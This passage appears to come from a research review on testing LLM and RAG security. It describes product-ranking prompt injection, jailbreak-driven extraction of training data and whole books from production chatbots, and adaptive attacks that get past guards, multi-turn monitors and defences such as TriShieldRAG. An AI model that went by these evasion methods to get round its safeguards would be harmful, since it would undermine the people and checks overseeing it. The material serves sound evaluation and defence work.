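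The book was probably also in the model's training data, so the model may have reproduced it from memory. In the published example, however, the output contains line markers that the GPT's file browser adds, so at least that text came from the attached file. The team stopped at 100 queries because OpenAI allowed only a small number per day. A daily limit slows anyone trying to copy a large store, but it doesn't prevent leaks.

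### Promoting a product: two protocols

Parts of a system other than its guardrails also affect attacks. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the retriever and reranker, which were not designed to stop attacks, affect prompt injection rather than extraction. The attacker edits a product's description so that a shopping assistant will recommend the product. Earlier studies had reported success rates of around 80% for the strongest attacks of this kind.

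Yin and colleagues compare two ways of testing them:

- Under the frozen-context protocol, the researcher starts from a fixed list of documents and replaces one of them with its edited version. The edited document is always on the list. In earlier studies, the list went directly to the generator.

- Under the end-to-end protocol, the researcher puts the edited document back in the store, indexes the store again and runs every stage. The edit may change whether the retriever selects the document at all.

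The store was a collection of Amazon product listings. The retriever passed ten products to the reranker, which passed its top five to the generator, and the generator recommended three. Yin and colleagues ran everything once with BM25 and once with a dense retriever, and used the same small model, Qwen3-8B, as reranker and generator. They tested seven attacks from three families:

- Instruction override adds a fixed block of instructions to the listing.

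- Three attacks use a language model to write and refine the added text. They are CORE-review, CORE-reason and a version of TAP, the jailbreak from the opening example, adapted to product rankings.

- Three gradient-based attacks, SRP, RAF and STS, search for effective strings of tokens using the target model's internal workings.

For each retriever, they drew 200 shopping queries and attacked the products that ranked sixth and tenth for each query after reranking, which would not normally reach the generator. These products ranged from exact matches to irrelevant results.

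### One attack, 200 targets

The instruction-override attack shows where an attack can fail. These are the results for the 200 targets at rank 10, with BM25 as the retriever:

| | Frozen context | End to end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retriever returns the edited product in its top 10 | 200 (assumed) | 101 |
| Reranker puts it in the top 5, so it reaches the generator | 130 | 31 |
| Generator recommends it | 82 | 24 |

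The attack success rate is 41% in the frozen-context test and 12% in the end-to-end test. This frozen-context test still includes the reranker, so it leaves out only the edit's effect on retrieval. Adding instructions makes a listing less similar to the shopper's query, and BM25 no longer returned about half of the edited products.

In the end-to-end test, the attack mostly failed before the edited products reached the generator. The generator recommended 24 of the 31 that did reach it (77%), compared with 82 of 130 (63%) in the frozen test, so it was no more resistant to the attack end to end.

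Multiplying separate rates would have given the wrong answer here too. The retriever kept 50.5% of the targets, and the frozen-context success rate was 41%. If the two were independent, there would have been about 41 successes, but there were 24. The reranker sent only 31% of the products that passed retrieval on to the generator, compared with 65% in the frozen test.

Part of the reason may be the order in which the reranker receives the documents. The frozen test put the edited product last, a position that Yin and colleagues found favours the attack. When they moved edited products from sixth to tenth place on the list, the share that the reranker put in its top three rose by about 35 percentage points for this attack. In the full pipeline, the retriever determines the position, so the attacker may not get the most favourable one.

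### Results by type of attack

Yin and colleagues also ran a side experiment on position, in which they gave the generator the ten retrieved products without a reranker, with the edited product last on the list. This is the closest of their tests to the protocol of earlier studies. The table compares its results with the other two, for targets at rank 10 and averaged over both retrievers.

| Attack | Directly to the generator | Frozen context, with reranker | End to end |
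|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction override | 11% | 44% | 15% |
| CORE-review | 30% | 55% | 47% |
| CORE-reason | 31% | 50% | 54% |
| TAP | 78% | 57% | 40% |
| Each gradient-based attack | 1–2% | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Average of the seven attacks | 22% | 30% | 23% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier protocols substantially overstated how often these attacks succeed. Their figures support this for TAP, which succeeded nearly twice as often when they gave the products directly to the generator as when they ran the whole pipeline. TAP lost little at retrieval, but the reranker often ranked its products below the top five. Instruction override did much worse in the whole pipeline than in the frozen test with a reranker.

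However, three of the four attacks that worked at all did better end to end than in the direct test, and the average over all seven was about the same in both. The direct test would have understated CORE-reason's success by 23 percentage points. The two CORE attacks and instruction override also did better end to end than in a direct test that put the edited product sixth on the list, a position that works better with the generator.

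The gradient-based attacks are also weak evidence for the conclusion. Yin and colleagues report that these attacks collapse in the full pipeline, but the attacks hardly worked in any of the three tests. The retriever and reranker therefore don't explain the higher rates in earlier studies. The cause could be the choice of model, the number of competing products or the way those studies scored success. Yin and colleagues halved the search steps for STS to save computing time, but found that more steps mostly brought no improvement.

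### How a fuller pipeline can help an attacker

The reranker is the main reason some attacks did better in the full pipeline. In a separate test by Yin and colleagues with the retrieved list held fixed, adding a reranker raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, because the reranker moved edited products up the list. Sending only the top five products to the generator, instead of all ten, then lowered the rate by 4.6 points. A reranker that is a language model can also follow planted instructions, so the attacker has two chances to influence the result.

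Retrieval can also help an attack. CORE-reason succeeded slightly more often end to end than in the frozen test, because its added text stays close to the shopper's query and retrievers rank such text highly. The effect was strongest with the dense retriever, which returned 98.5% of CORE-reason's targets. For the other attacks, the choice of retriever made little consistent difference.

The gap between frozen and end-to-end results also depends on the target's starting rank. For targets at rank 6, the average success rate fell only from 34.3% in the frozen test to 32.0% end to end with BM25, and it rose from 31.4% to 34.1% with the dense retriever. CORE-reason's rate with the dense retriever rose from 55.0% to 75.5%. Testing only rank 6 would have made frozen context look like a fairly good approximation on average, although the frozen test still overstated the success rate of instruction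 override.

Tests should therefore include retrieval and reranking, but adding them won't necessarily lower the attack success rate. Their effect depends on whether the attack keeps the document relevant to the query. Similarly, in the extraction benchmark, the attack queries that held up best against the similarity threshold were those that resembled the stored documents.

The exact rates apply only to this pipeline. Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B partly because earlier work had found it highly vulnerable, and they gave the system only product titles and descriptions. A real shop can also use ratings and sales figures, which an attacker can't easily forge, so the end-to-end rates may still be too high. But the targets started outside the top five, and an attacker whose product already ranked well would need a smaller rise in rank.

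### Adding a guard model

Yin and colleagues also tested whether guard models could recognise the edited listings. They scored each guard by F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. With equal numbers of edited and clean listings, none of the three off-the-shelf guards could handle all the attacks:

- Prompt Guard 2 had an F1 of 96% for instruction override and 81% for STS, but it missed nearly all of the listings edited by TAP, CORE-review and CORE-reason. It raised no false alarms.

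- Llama Guard 4 scored 74% for STS and no more than 26% for any other attack.

- Qwen3Guard reached 42% for TAP and practically nothing for the rest.

Prompt Guard 2 therefore caught nearly all instruction-override attempts, which seldom worked end to end, but missed the three attacks that worked best. Installing it would make almost no difference to CORE-review and CORE-reason, which succeeded about half the time. An average detection rate over the seven attacks would hide this difference between them.

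Yin and colleagues got much better results after training Prompt Guard 2 further on edited and clean listings for 104 of the queries, with an average F1 of 96.9% on new queries. But the training listings included examples of all seven attacks, so the test shows that the guard can recognise known attacks on new products, not that it would catch an eighth type or a version of CORE-reason adapted to avoid it. The off-the-shelf guards failed on the same attacks, which suggests that training on similar ones is necessary.

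The trained guard's F1 fell to 81.2% when about one listing in ten had been edited, and about 29% of its flags were wrong. Edited listings would probably be much rarer in a real catalogue, so the guard would have the same problem as LlamaGuard with chatbot requests. The balanced test implies a false positive rate of nearly 3%. If one listing in 1,000 were an attack, that rate would mean almost 30 false alarms for every attack caught.

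## Extracting training data from chat products

The operator of a RAG system can delete a document from the store or restrict who may read it. Training data is harder to remove because a model that memorises a passage encodes it in its weights, the numbers it uses to generate text. In 2023, a standard test extracted almost no memorised text from ChatGPT, but a test designed for ChatGPT extracted about 150 times as much. The standard test had therefore greatly understated the danger, unlike the jailbreak tests on bare models, which had overstated the danger from filtered products.

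### Confirming that an output is training text

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, define a passage as extractable if someone who can't see the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. A passage is "discoverable" if the model produces the rest of it when a tester who has the training data supplies the start. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that the usual version of this second test supplies 50 tokens and requires the next 50 to match exactly. They found significantly more memorised text when they also counted near-exact matches.

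A match of fifty tokens, or about 38 words, is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Nasr and colleagues checked for accidental overlaps between a large training collection and news articles published after the collection was assembled. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

OpenAI hadn't published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues combined four public collections into nine terabytes of text and searched it for ChatGPT's outputs. This method misses many matches. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, compared with 70 in the nine terabytes.

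### What open models revealed

Nasr and colleagues began with base models, which are trained to continue text but not to chat. They had nine open models generate a billion tokens each, and between 0.16% and 1.44% of the tokens were part of a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. For eight models with downloadable weights but undisclosed training data, the range was 0.03% to 0.79%.

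These are shares of the model's output, not of its training data. A model that repeated one memorised passage thousands of times would have a high rate but reveal almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues therefore also counted different memorised 50-token sequences, and found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million per open model. Researchers who had earlier attacked GPT-2 confirmed only about 600 memorised examples, because they had to look up each output by hand. Nasr and colleagues concluded that existing attacks had worked much better than anyone could verify.

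They also compared the two definitions on a set of passages from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B, one of the open models:

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extracted by the attack | 1,799 | 618 | 2,417 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 | 14,230 |
| Total | 5,010 | 11,637 | 16,647 |

The attack extracted 36% of the discoverable passages, meaning those the model completes when given their true opening. A quarter of the passages the attack extracted were ones the model failed to complete even with the true opening. The two tests together recovered 5,628 passages, more than either did alone, so the model must have memorised at least that many.

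### The low rate for ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues then tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, through OpenAI's API. They adapted the attack they had used on the open models and collected 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% belonged to copied passages, a lower rate than for any other model in the study. The rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that isn't conversational, was 0.85%. This difference made it look as though alignment, the training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant that refuses some requests, had nearly stopped the model from reproducing its training data.

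ChatGPT was the least private model in the study when researchers used a test designed for it, although the standard test had made it look the most private. It produced training text about 150 times as often under the new test, which implies a rate of around 3%. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found that 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

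Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while the instruct model completed 75%. The researchers inferred that alignment can hide memorised text without removing it, and that the text probably came from the original training on web data, since both models had memorised it.

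The exact percentages need some caution. The test used only passages that the attack had recovered, which don't represent everything the model had memorised. The instruct model had some alignment training and is only a stand-in for the original base model, which OpenAI never released. But the main inference doesn't depend on the exact percentages. The model had produced all 1,000 passages, so it must have stored them, yet the standard test missed more than nine in ten.

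It is less clear why the standard test failed. Refusal training may be the reason. Another possibility is that the test relies on the model continuing a message, whereas a chat model answers it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat some random words and carry on from there, it repeated them and offered to help. If the second explanation is right, much of the apparent protection came from a mismatch between the test and the product. The experiments also didn't isolate the effect of any output filter that OpenAI may have been running.

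Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI at the end of August, and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI worked with them to mitigate it. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried, so its 3% rate is evidence about one model in 2023. But aligned models remained vulnerable to extraction. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) developed two attacks that undo a model's alignment, and recovered thousands of training examples.

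### Whole books from four products

The passages in the 2023 study were mostly short, and the attacker couldn't choose them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover particular books. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the companies' APIs. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and kept asking for more if it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt.

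They measured success by the share of the book that the model reproduced:

share recovered = words in long matching passages ÷ words in the book

A passage counted only if it came in the right order and contained at least 100 matching words with only small gaps between them. The researchers chose this strict rule to exclude chance resemblances, and accepted that it would miss some real copying.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with the cost of the requests for more text:

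| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

A tester who tried only the plain request would have recorded no leak from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4.1. After the jailbreak, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never refused again in the final experiments, and the researchers recovered nearly the whole book. GPT-4.1 always refused eventually, in this case at the end of the first chapter. Refusals that continued throughout the conversation therefore limited the leak far more than a refusal at the start.

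A more intensive procedure, which also used more of the book's real text, recovered more of the book from GPT-4.1, so the model's 4.0% result doesn't show that it had memorised little. Google's API guard against reciting copyrighted material cut off some early runs but didn't prevent the 76.8% result. Grok 3 refused during only one book, *1984*, after reproducing some of the text.

The study covered thirteen books that the models could have seen in training. Harry Potter was not typical of them, as most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. Ahmed and colleagues mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was known to have memorised, and they mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States, and at least 32% of three others. Even a small percentage can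 be a long extract, as the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced was about 3,700 words.

As a check, the researchers tested all four models on a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. None could continue it. This supports the claim that the other matches came from memory, but a failure alone doesn't show that a book was missing from the training data. The models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that appears in a common training collection.

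The results are not a ranking of the four products, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings for each one to get as much text as they could and used a jailbreak on only two. They cite Chouldechova and colleagues' argument about fair comparisons and say they are only describing what happened in particular experiments.

The researchers notified all four companies in September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface, although Anthropic may simply have been retiring an older model. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

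### Stored text and recoverable text

The studies involve three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- the text that the model has stored
- the text that a standard test recovers
- the text that a determined user of the product recovers

A successful extraction proves that the model has stored at least that much, but a failed attempt sets no upper limit because another prompt may work. The 0.02% for ChatGPT was a fair measure of what one test recovered, and was misleading only as an estimate of either of the other two quantities.

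A model can store far more text than a given prompt extracts. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 descriptions of passages from copyrighted books. Tishler (2026) reports in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* that the models reproduced almost none of the original wording. After further training on other books, they reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Further training on synthetic text had almost no such effect, which is good evidence that the models had already stored the wording. Before the further training, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced almost nothing in response to these descriptions, although Ahmed and colleagues got most of a Harry Potter book from it with a plain request.

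### Privacy, copyright and deployment

A privacy claim, such as a developer's assurance that a model won't reveal people's personal details, depends mainly on what the model has stored. Even many failed attacks can't establish the claim, because a single leak would disprove it. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend testing for discoverable memorisation, which is easier to measure than what an attacker can extract. They suggest that testing ChatGPT's original base model would have shown the problem, but outsiders had no access to it.

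The seriousness of a privacy failure still depends partly on what an attacker can recover. The 2023 attack revealed details of dozens of people, but the attacker couldn't choose whose. An attack that could retrieve a named person's address would be much worse, even with a lower overall success rate.

An average rate is of little use in a copyright claim, because the claim concerns a particular work. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) makes this point. It measured memorisation of 200 books and found that it varied enormously between books and models. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) mentions a rate of 0.00012% that is disputed in court. If that is a share of answers, it amounts to 1,200 in every billion, and a novelist still could not tell from it whether any of those answers contained her book.

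How easily a user can recover the text may also matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases. If they are right, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to a plain request would be stronger evidence of a copy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's after 258 jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's lawyers have made a similar argument against The New York Times, saying that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way", according to Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry*.

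Courts have not settled whether text memorised by a model infringes copyright. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two US rulings in 2025, the judges found no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' works. A German court held that both the output and the text memorised in the model can infringe copyright, and OpenAI appealed. If that ruling stands, memorised text could infringe in Germany even if no one extracts it, whereas a US claimant would probably have to show that the text can be extracted.

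A company deciding whether to deploy a chat product needs to know what training data a determined user could extract from the complete product, including its filters and account limits, and at what cost. Having to spend $120 and send hundreds of requests may be enough to deter people from extracting a published novel, because anyone can buy the book for less. The same cost would deter few people if the model had memorised a company's trade secrets, which they couldn't buy elsewhere.

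The company also has to consider what access it may offer later. Customers who can train the model further, as Liu and colleagues did, may recover text that no user of the chat product could. If the company releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the product's filters. In both cases, the amount of training text the model has stored matters more than the results of tests on the chat product.

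## Defended systems tested with attacks adapted to the defence

If researchers choose their attacks without regard to the defence, a low attack success rate may show only that those particular attacks no longer work. Similarly, the standard extraction test found almost nothing in ChatGPT because the test was designed for a different kind of model. Researchers can use adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, to test whether other attacks would work.

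### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers first learned this from image classifiers, programs that label what a picture contains. An attacker can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Many teams published defences against them that other teams then broke.

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, recount three well-known cases. Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and all ten failed once the attack targeted the statistic that each method measured. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single conference. Seven worked by obscuring the gradient, which an attacker uses to find the changes to a picture that will have the most effect. This stopped standard attacks but not tailored ones. Tramèr and colleagues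 later tested thirteen more defences, with the same outcome.

This work led to the principle that researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and can change strategy in response. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) connect this principle to Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. They found that none of the published language-model defences they examined was robust to strong adaptive attacks.

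Algorithms that need little compute break the defences of image classifiers more reliably than people do. Automated attacks on language models, however, are slow and unreliable, and skilled people often do better. A language-model defence that withstands an automated adaptive attack may therefore still fail against a person.

### TriShieldRAG against two attackers

TriShieldRAG is a defence against poisoned documents, which an attacker plants in a RAG system's store to make the system give a wrong answer. Mohanty and colleagues developed and tested it against a static and an adaptive attacker. They used 100 questions and the 2.68 million Wikipedia passages of Natural Questions, a standard question-answering collection. For each question, they planted five documents from an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG, all supporting the same wrong answer, such as that the Titanic sank in the Pacific.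 The retriever returned five documents per question, and an attack succeeded if the system gave the planted answer.

The defence has three stages:

- The ingest guard scores each document separately for signs of an attack and blocks it if the score is 0.5 or more.

- The retrieval scorer gives each retrieved document a trust score and drops documents that score below 0.35.

- The consensus stage puts the question to three models from different companies and looks for agreement between at least two. If it finds too little, it discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and holds a second vote.

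These are the attack success rates, with results for a second collection, HotpotQA:

| Attack | Natural Questions, no defence | Natural Questions, full defence | HotpotQA, no defence | HotpotQA, full defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Static | 79% | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Adaptive | 56% | 62% | 86% | 85% |

The adaptive attacker changed two formatting details in the documents and left the false text unchanged. With these changes, all 500 documents got past the ingest guard, on these two collections and on a third.

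The guard blocked the static attack's planted documents for 99 of the 100 questions. This left the other two stages almost nothing to stop, so the 1% result was no evidence that they worked. Each static document scored exactly 0.5, the lowest score that the guard blocks, and the whole score came from a single indicator. One of the guard's three detectors was inactive because the code never gave it the data it needed. A repaired guard might do better, but nobody has tested one.

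### How discarding documents can help the attacker

The retrieval scorer calculates trust as

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance reflects how reliable the source is. Consistency measures how many words a document shares with the other retrieved documents. Relevance is the retriever's score, and it has the lowest weight because attackers write their documents to score well on it.

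The consistency score works only if genuine documents dominate the retrieved set. Planted documents all argue for the same false claim, so they share more vocabulary than genuine passages by different writers. Mohanty and colleagues had expected planted documents to start scoring higher once they made up half of the set. They did so at 21% on Natural Questions and 25% on HotpotQA, so two planted documents out of five were enough on those datasets. The threshold was 56% on MS MARCO, a collection of web pages.

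When four of the five retrieved documents are planted, they support one another, so the genuine document may get the lowest trust score. If it does and the three models disagree, the consensus stage discards it, whereas an undefended system would have kept it, and votes again on the rest. Agreement among the models does not prevent a wrong answer, because they all read the same documents. When all five were planted, average agreement was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time.

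Mohanty and colleagues give this as the reason the defended system did worse on Natural Questions, 62% against 56%. Their own counts cast doubt on it. In a separate experiment, they fixed the number of planted documents among the five and counted how often the consensus stage threw out a genuine one:

| Planted documents, of 5 | Attack success | Questions on which it discarded a genuine document, of 100 |
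|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2% | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0 |

The system threw out genuine documents mostly when there was no attack. It never did so when planted documents were in the majority, although the explanation requires it to in that case. One possible reason is that the researchers labelled the planted documents as coming from an untrusted source, which gave genuine documents a 0.18 advantage in trust score. A real attacker would use an ordinary label, so the mechanism could do more harm in practice than it did in this test.

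Voting may also have contributed to the higher rate. The undefended system used a single model, but in the defended system, two smaller models sometimes outvoted Claude when it had the right answer.

The evidence that TriShieldRAG does harm is therefore fairly weak. The difference was six percentage points on one collection, and there was none on the other. The repeated runs used the same 100 questions, so they show how much the models' answers vary but not whether the gap would hold for other questions.

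The claim that the defence gives no protection also depends on which attacks are compared. With no defence, the adaptive documents did worse than the static ones on Natural Questions, 56% against 79%, probably because the new formatting made the retriever less likely to select them. An attacker who faced no defence would therefore use the static documents and succeed 79% of the time. TriShieldRAG would force the same attacker to switch to the adaptive documents, which succeed against it 62% of the time. On this measure the defence lowers attack success by 17 points on Natural Questions and 4 on HotpotQA. The reduction is small for a system that may need six model calls per question instead of one, and a more sophisticated adaptive attack might remove it.

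### An audit with jailbreaks in ordinary language

A defence can also fail against attackers who know nothing about it, if their attacks differ from those its developers had in mind. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences that examine or alter the user's input. Developers had tested most of them on jailbreaks produced by automated search, many of which contain strings of odd characters. The audit used 100 static jailbreaks written in ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios, from more than 40 public sources.

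They ran six open-weight models on a local machine, without the moderation that a company's own service would add. For each defence they wrote down what it assumes about attacks and how it should fail if the assumption is wrong, and only then looked at the results. The defences were:

- SmoothLLM, which makes ten copies of the prompt with random character changes and takes a majority vote on the results

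- Self-Denoised Smoothing, which hides some of the words, has the model fill them in, and votes over several versions

- Semantic Smoothing, which rewrites the prompt in several ways and votes

- Erase-and-Check, which deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left

- perplexity filtering, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable

- a sequential monitor, which scores the whole conversation after each turn and can halt it

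The table gives attack success rates. The last column comes from a separate test in which the monitor was on and the attacker spread the request over four turns.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-Denoised | Semantic | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity | Four turns, with monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% | 11% | 1.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% | 21.0% |
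| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% | 43% | 52% | 59.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% | 20% | 11% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |

In 11 of the 30 single-turn combinations of model and defence, attack success was higher with the defence than without it. The largest increase was on Phi-4, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM's random characters leave the request intelligible but disturb the wording that the model's refusal training relies on. They call Phi-4's increase the largest effect in the study, although attack success on Granite fell by twice as much, from 56% to 28%, with Self-Denoised Smoothing.

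Five of the 11 increases, those with Erase-and-Check and perplexity filtering, are hard to attribute to the defences. As Pratap and colleagues describe them, these two defences only decide whether to block a prompt, so they shouldn't be able to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Differences between runs or errors by the automated judge are likelier causes, and could also explain some of the other six increases. The Phi-4 increase with SmoothLLM has a p-value of about 0.03, and chance alone would produce about one result that extreme in 30 comparisons.

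Attacks on Phi-4 succeeded more often with all three defences that alter the prompt and less often with both that only block, which is consistent with a real effect. But the three increases are measured against the same baseline of 100 prompts, so an unusually low baseline would have produced all of them.

Four of the six models refused every single-turn attack with no defence, so a defence could lower the single-turn success rate only for Granite and Phi-4. In the four-turn test, attacks on the other four models succeeded between 5% and 76% of the time. Pratap and colleagues conclude that single-turn results did not predict multi-turn results for any of the six models. This is slightly too strong, since the rates for Granite and OLMo changed by only four or five percentage points, but a perfect single-turn score was clearly a poor predictor of a model's four-turn result.

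The four-turn test included no runs without the monitor, so it can't show whether the monitor helped. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations where the attack succeeded and 15% of those where it failed. Its developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. The published method doesn't specify how to combine scores from different turns, so Pratap and colleagues chose their own rule. The monitor might do better with a different one.

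They recommend four steps for anyone who is thinking of deploying a defence:

1. Write down what the defence assumes about attacks. If its developers don't state the assumption, work it out from the design.

2. Check the arithmetic behind any guarantee. If a defence relies on a vote among altered copies of the prompt, for example, it needs at least six copies. With fewer, even a unanimous vote can't establish at the usual 95% confidence level that most altered copies would get the same result.

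3. Measure in both directions, and report the cases where the defence raises attack success.

4. Test at least one kind of multi-turn attack.

The list doesn't include an adaptive attack, and the TriShieldRAG results are a reason to add one. A defender who has completed the first step already knows which assumption the attack should break.

### What a falling success rate can hide

Attack success may fall because the system now gives correct answers or because it has stopped giving useful ones. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose a way to tell these apart for RAG systems. They put each question to the system four times, with and without planted documents and with and without the defence, and calculate:

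- prevention, the share of questions on which the defence changes the attacker's answer to something else

- introduction, the share on which the defence changes some other answer to the attacker's

- net reduction, which is prevention minus introduction and equals the fall in attack success

- clean-target change, the rise or fall in how often the defended system gives the attacker's answer when there are no planted documents

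TrustRAG filters suspicious documents and resolves conflicts between the rest. In a test on HotpotQA with one planted document per question, an adapted version of TrustRAG prevented 20 attacks in 100 and introduced 20, so attack success was 60% both with and without the defence, although 40 outcomes changed. The clean-target rate rose from 17% to 29%.

Most of the introductions, in which an attack appeared to succeed only with TrustRAG in place, were scoring errors. The scoring rule counted any answer that contained the attacker's text as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the system had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG looked useless under the original rule, but a language-model judge that checked whether the same answers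 endorsed the false one put attack success at 35% without TrustRAG and 11% with it.

One simple defence, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised attack success under the language-model judge from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

The results are less clear on whether TrustRAG still gave correct answers. On 200 HotpotQA questions with no planted documents, the judge marked 87 of the undefended system's answers as correct. With TrustRAG, the judge marked the answers to 20 of those 87 questions as correct and 5 as wrong, and was uncertain about the other 62. The system could therefore have lost between 5 and 67 of its 87 correct answers. TrustRAG's answers had a median length of about 170 words, which may have made them hard to grade. Dahal and Xiong leave the question open. Their results show that a lower attack success rate could hide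 a loss of usefulness, but not that it did so here.

### What the attacker has to know

Some adaptive tests, but not all, assume an attacker who knows more than any real one would. This is the usual objection to adaptive testing.

The attacker in the TriShieldRAG test needed to know only which feature the ingest guard looked for. A company that builds its own guard can keep such details secret, but many products use publicly available filters, which an attacker can download and study in private.

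An attacker can evade some defences without knowing they exist. Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that look for unusual differences between the retrieved documents' relevance scores. With one planted document per question on HotpotQA, the best detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks. With five, they caught none of 96, because every retrieved document was planted and none stood out. An attacker might plant five documents simply to improve the odds of success.

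Knowing the defence can help an attacker a great deal, but not on every model. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared attacks chosen with and without regard to the defence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average risk remaining with the defence in place was 0.87 on Gemma 3 when the attacks were chosen with the defence in mind and 0.57 when they were not. The corresponding figures were 0.64 and 0.48 on Gemma 4, and about 0.04 in both cases on Qwen 3.8. Cutting the attacker's budget for choosing attacks to a quarter made little difference on the Gemma models, so knowing the defence mattered more on those models than having extra tries.

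Nasr and colleagues assume a strong attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard that would be. Some of their automated attacks also received a detector's confidence score after each try, which a live product would rarely reveal. But human participants succeeded with only limited information and feedback, so the results don't depend entirely on these advantages.

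### How many queries a real service would allow

The number of queries attackers send also varies widely. The TriShieldRAG attacker sent the system no queries, so a query limit would make no difference. That attacker did need permission to add documents to the store, which is easy to get on a public wiki and much harder to get in a company archive that only staff can edit.

Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested an attacker that sees only the target's replies, as any customer would. Across 21 scenarios, 0–1% of attacks succeeded on the first message and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds, a number most chat products would allow. Repetition may explain much of the increase, since a 1% chance per message would give 14% over 15 independent tries even if the attacker learned nothing from the replies.

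GCG, the jailbreak that searches for a string of characters, needs far more queries. Nasr and colleagues put its standard search at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short string. An ordinary account that sent so many similar requests would probably hit a limit or attract attention. The attacker could instead run the search on an open model and send only the finished string to the product, as PLeak did to extract system prompts, but a string that works on one model may fail on another.

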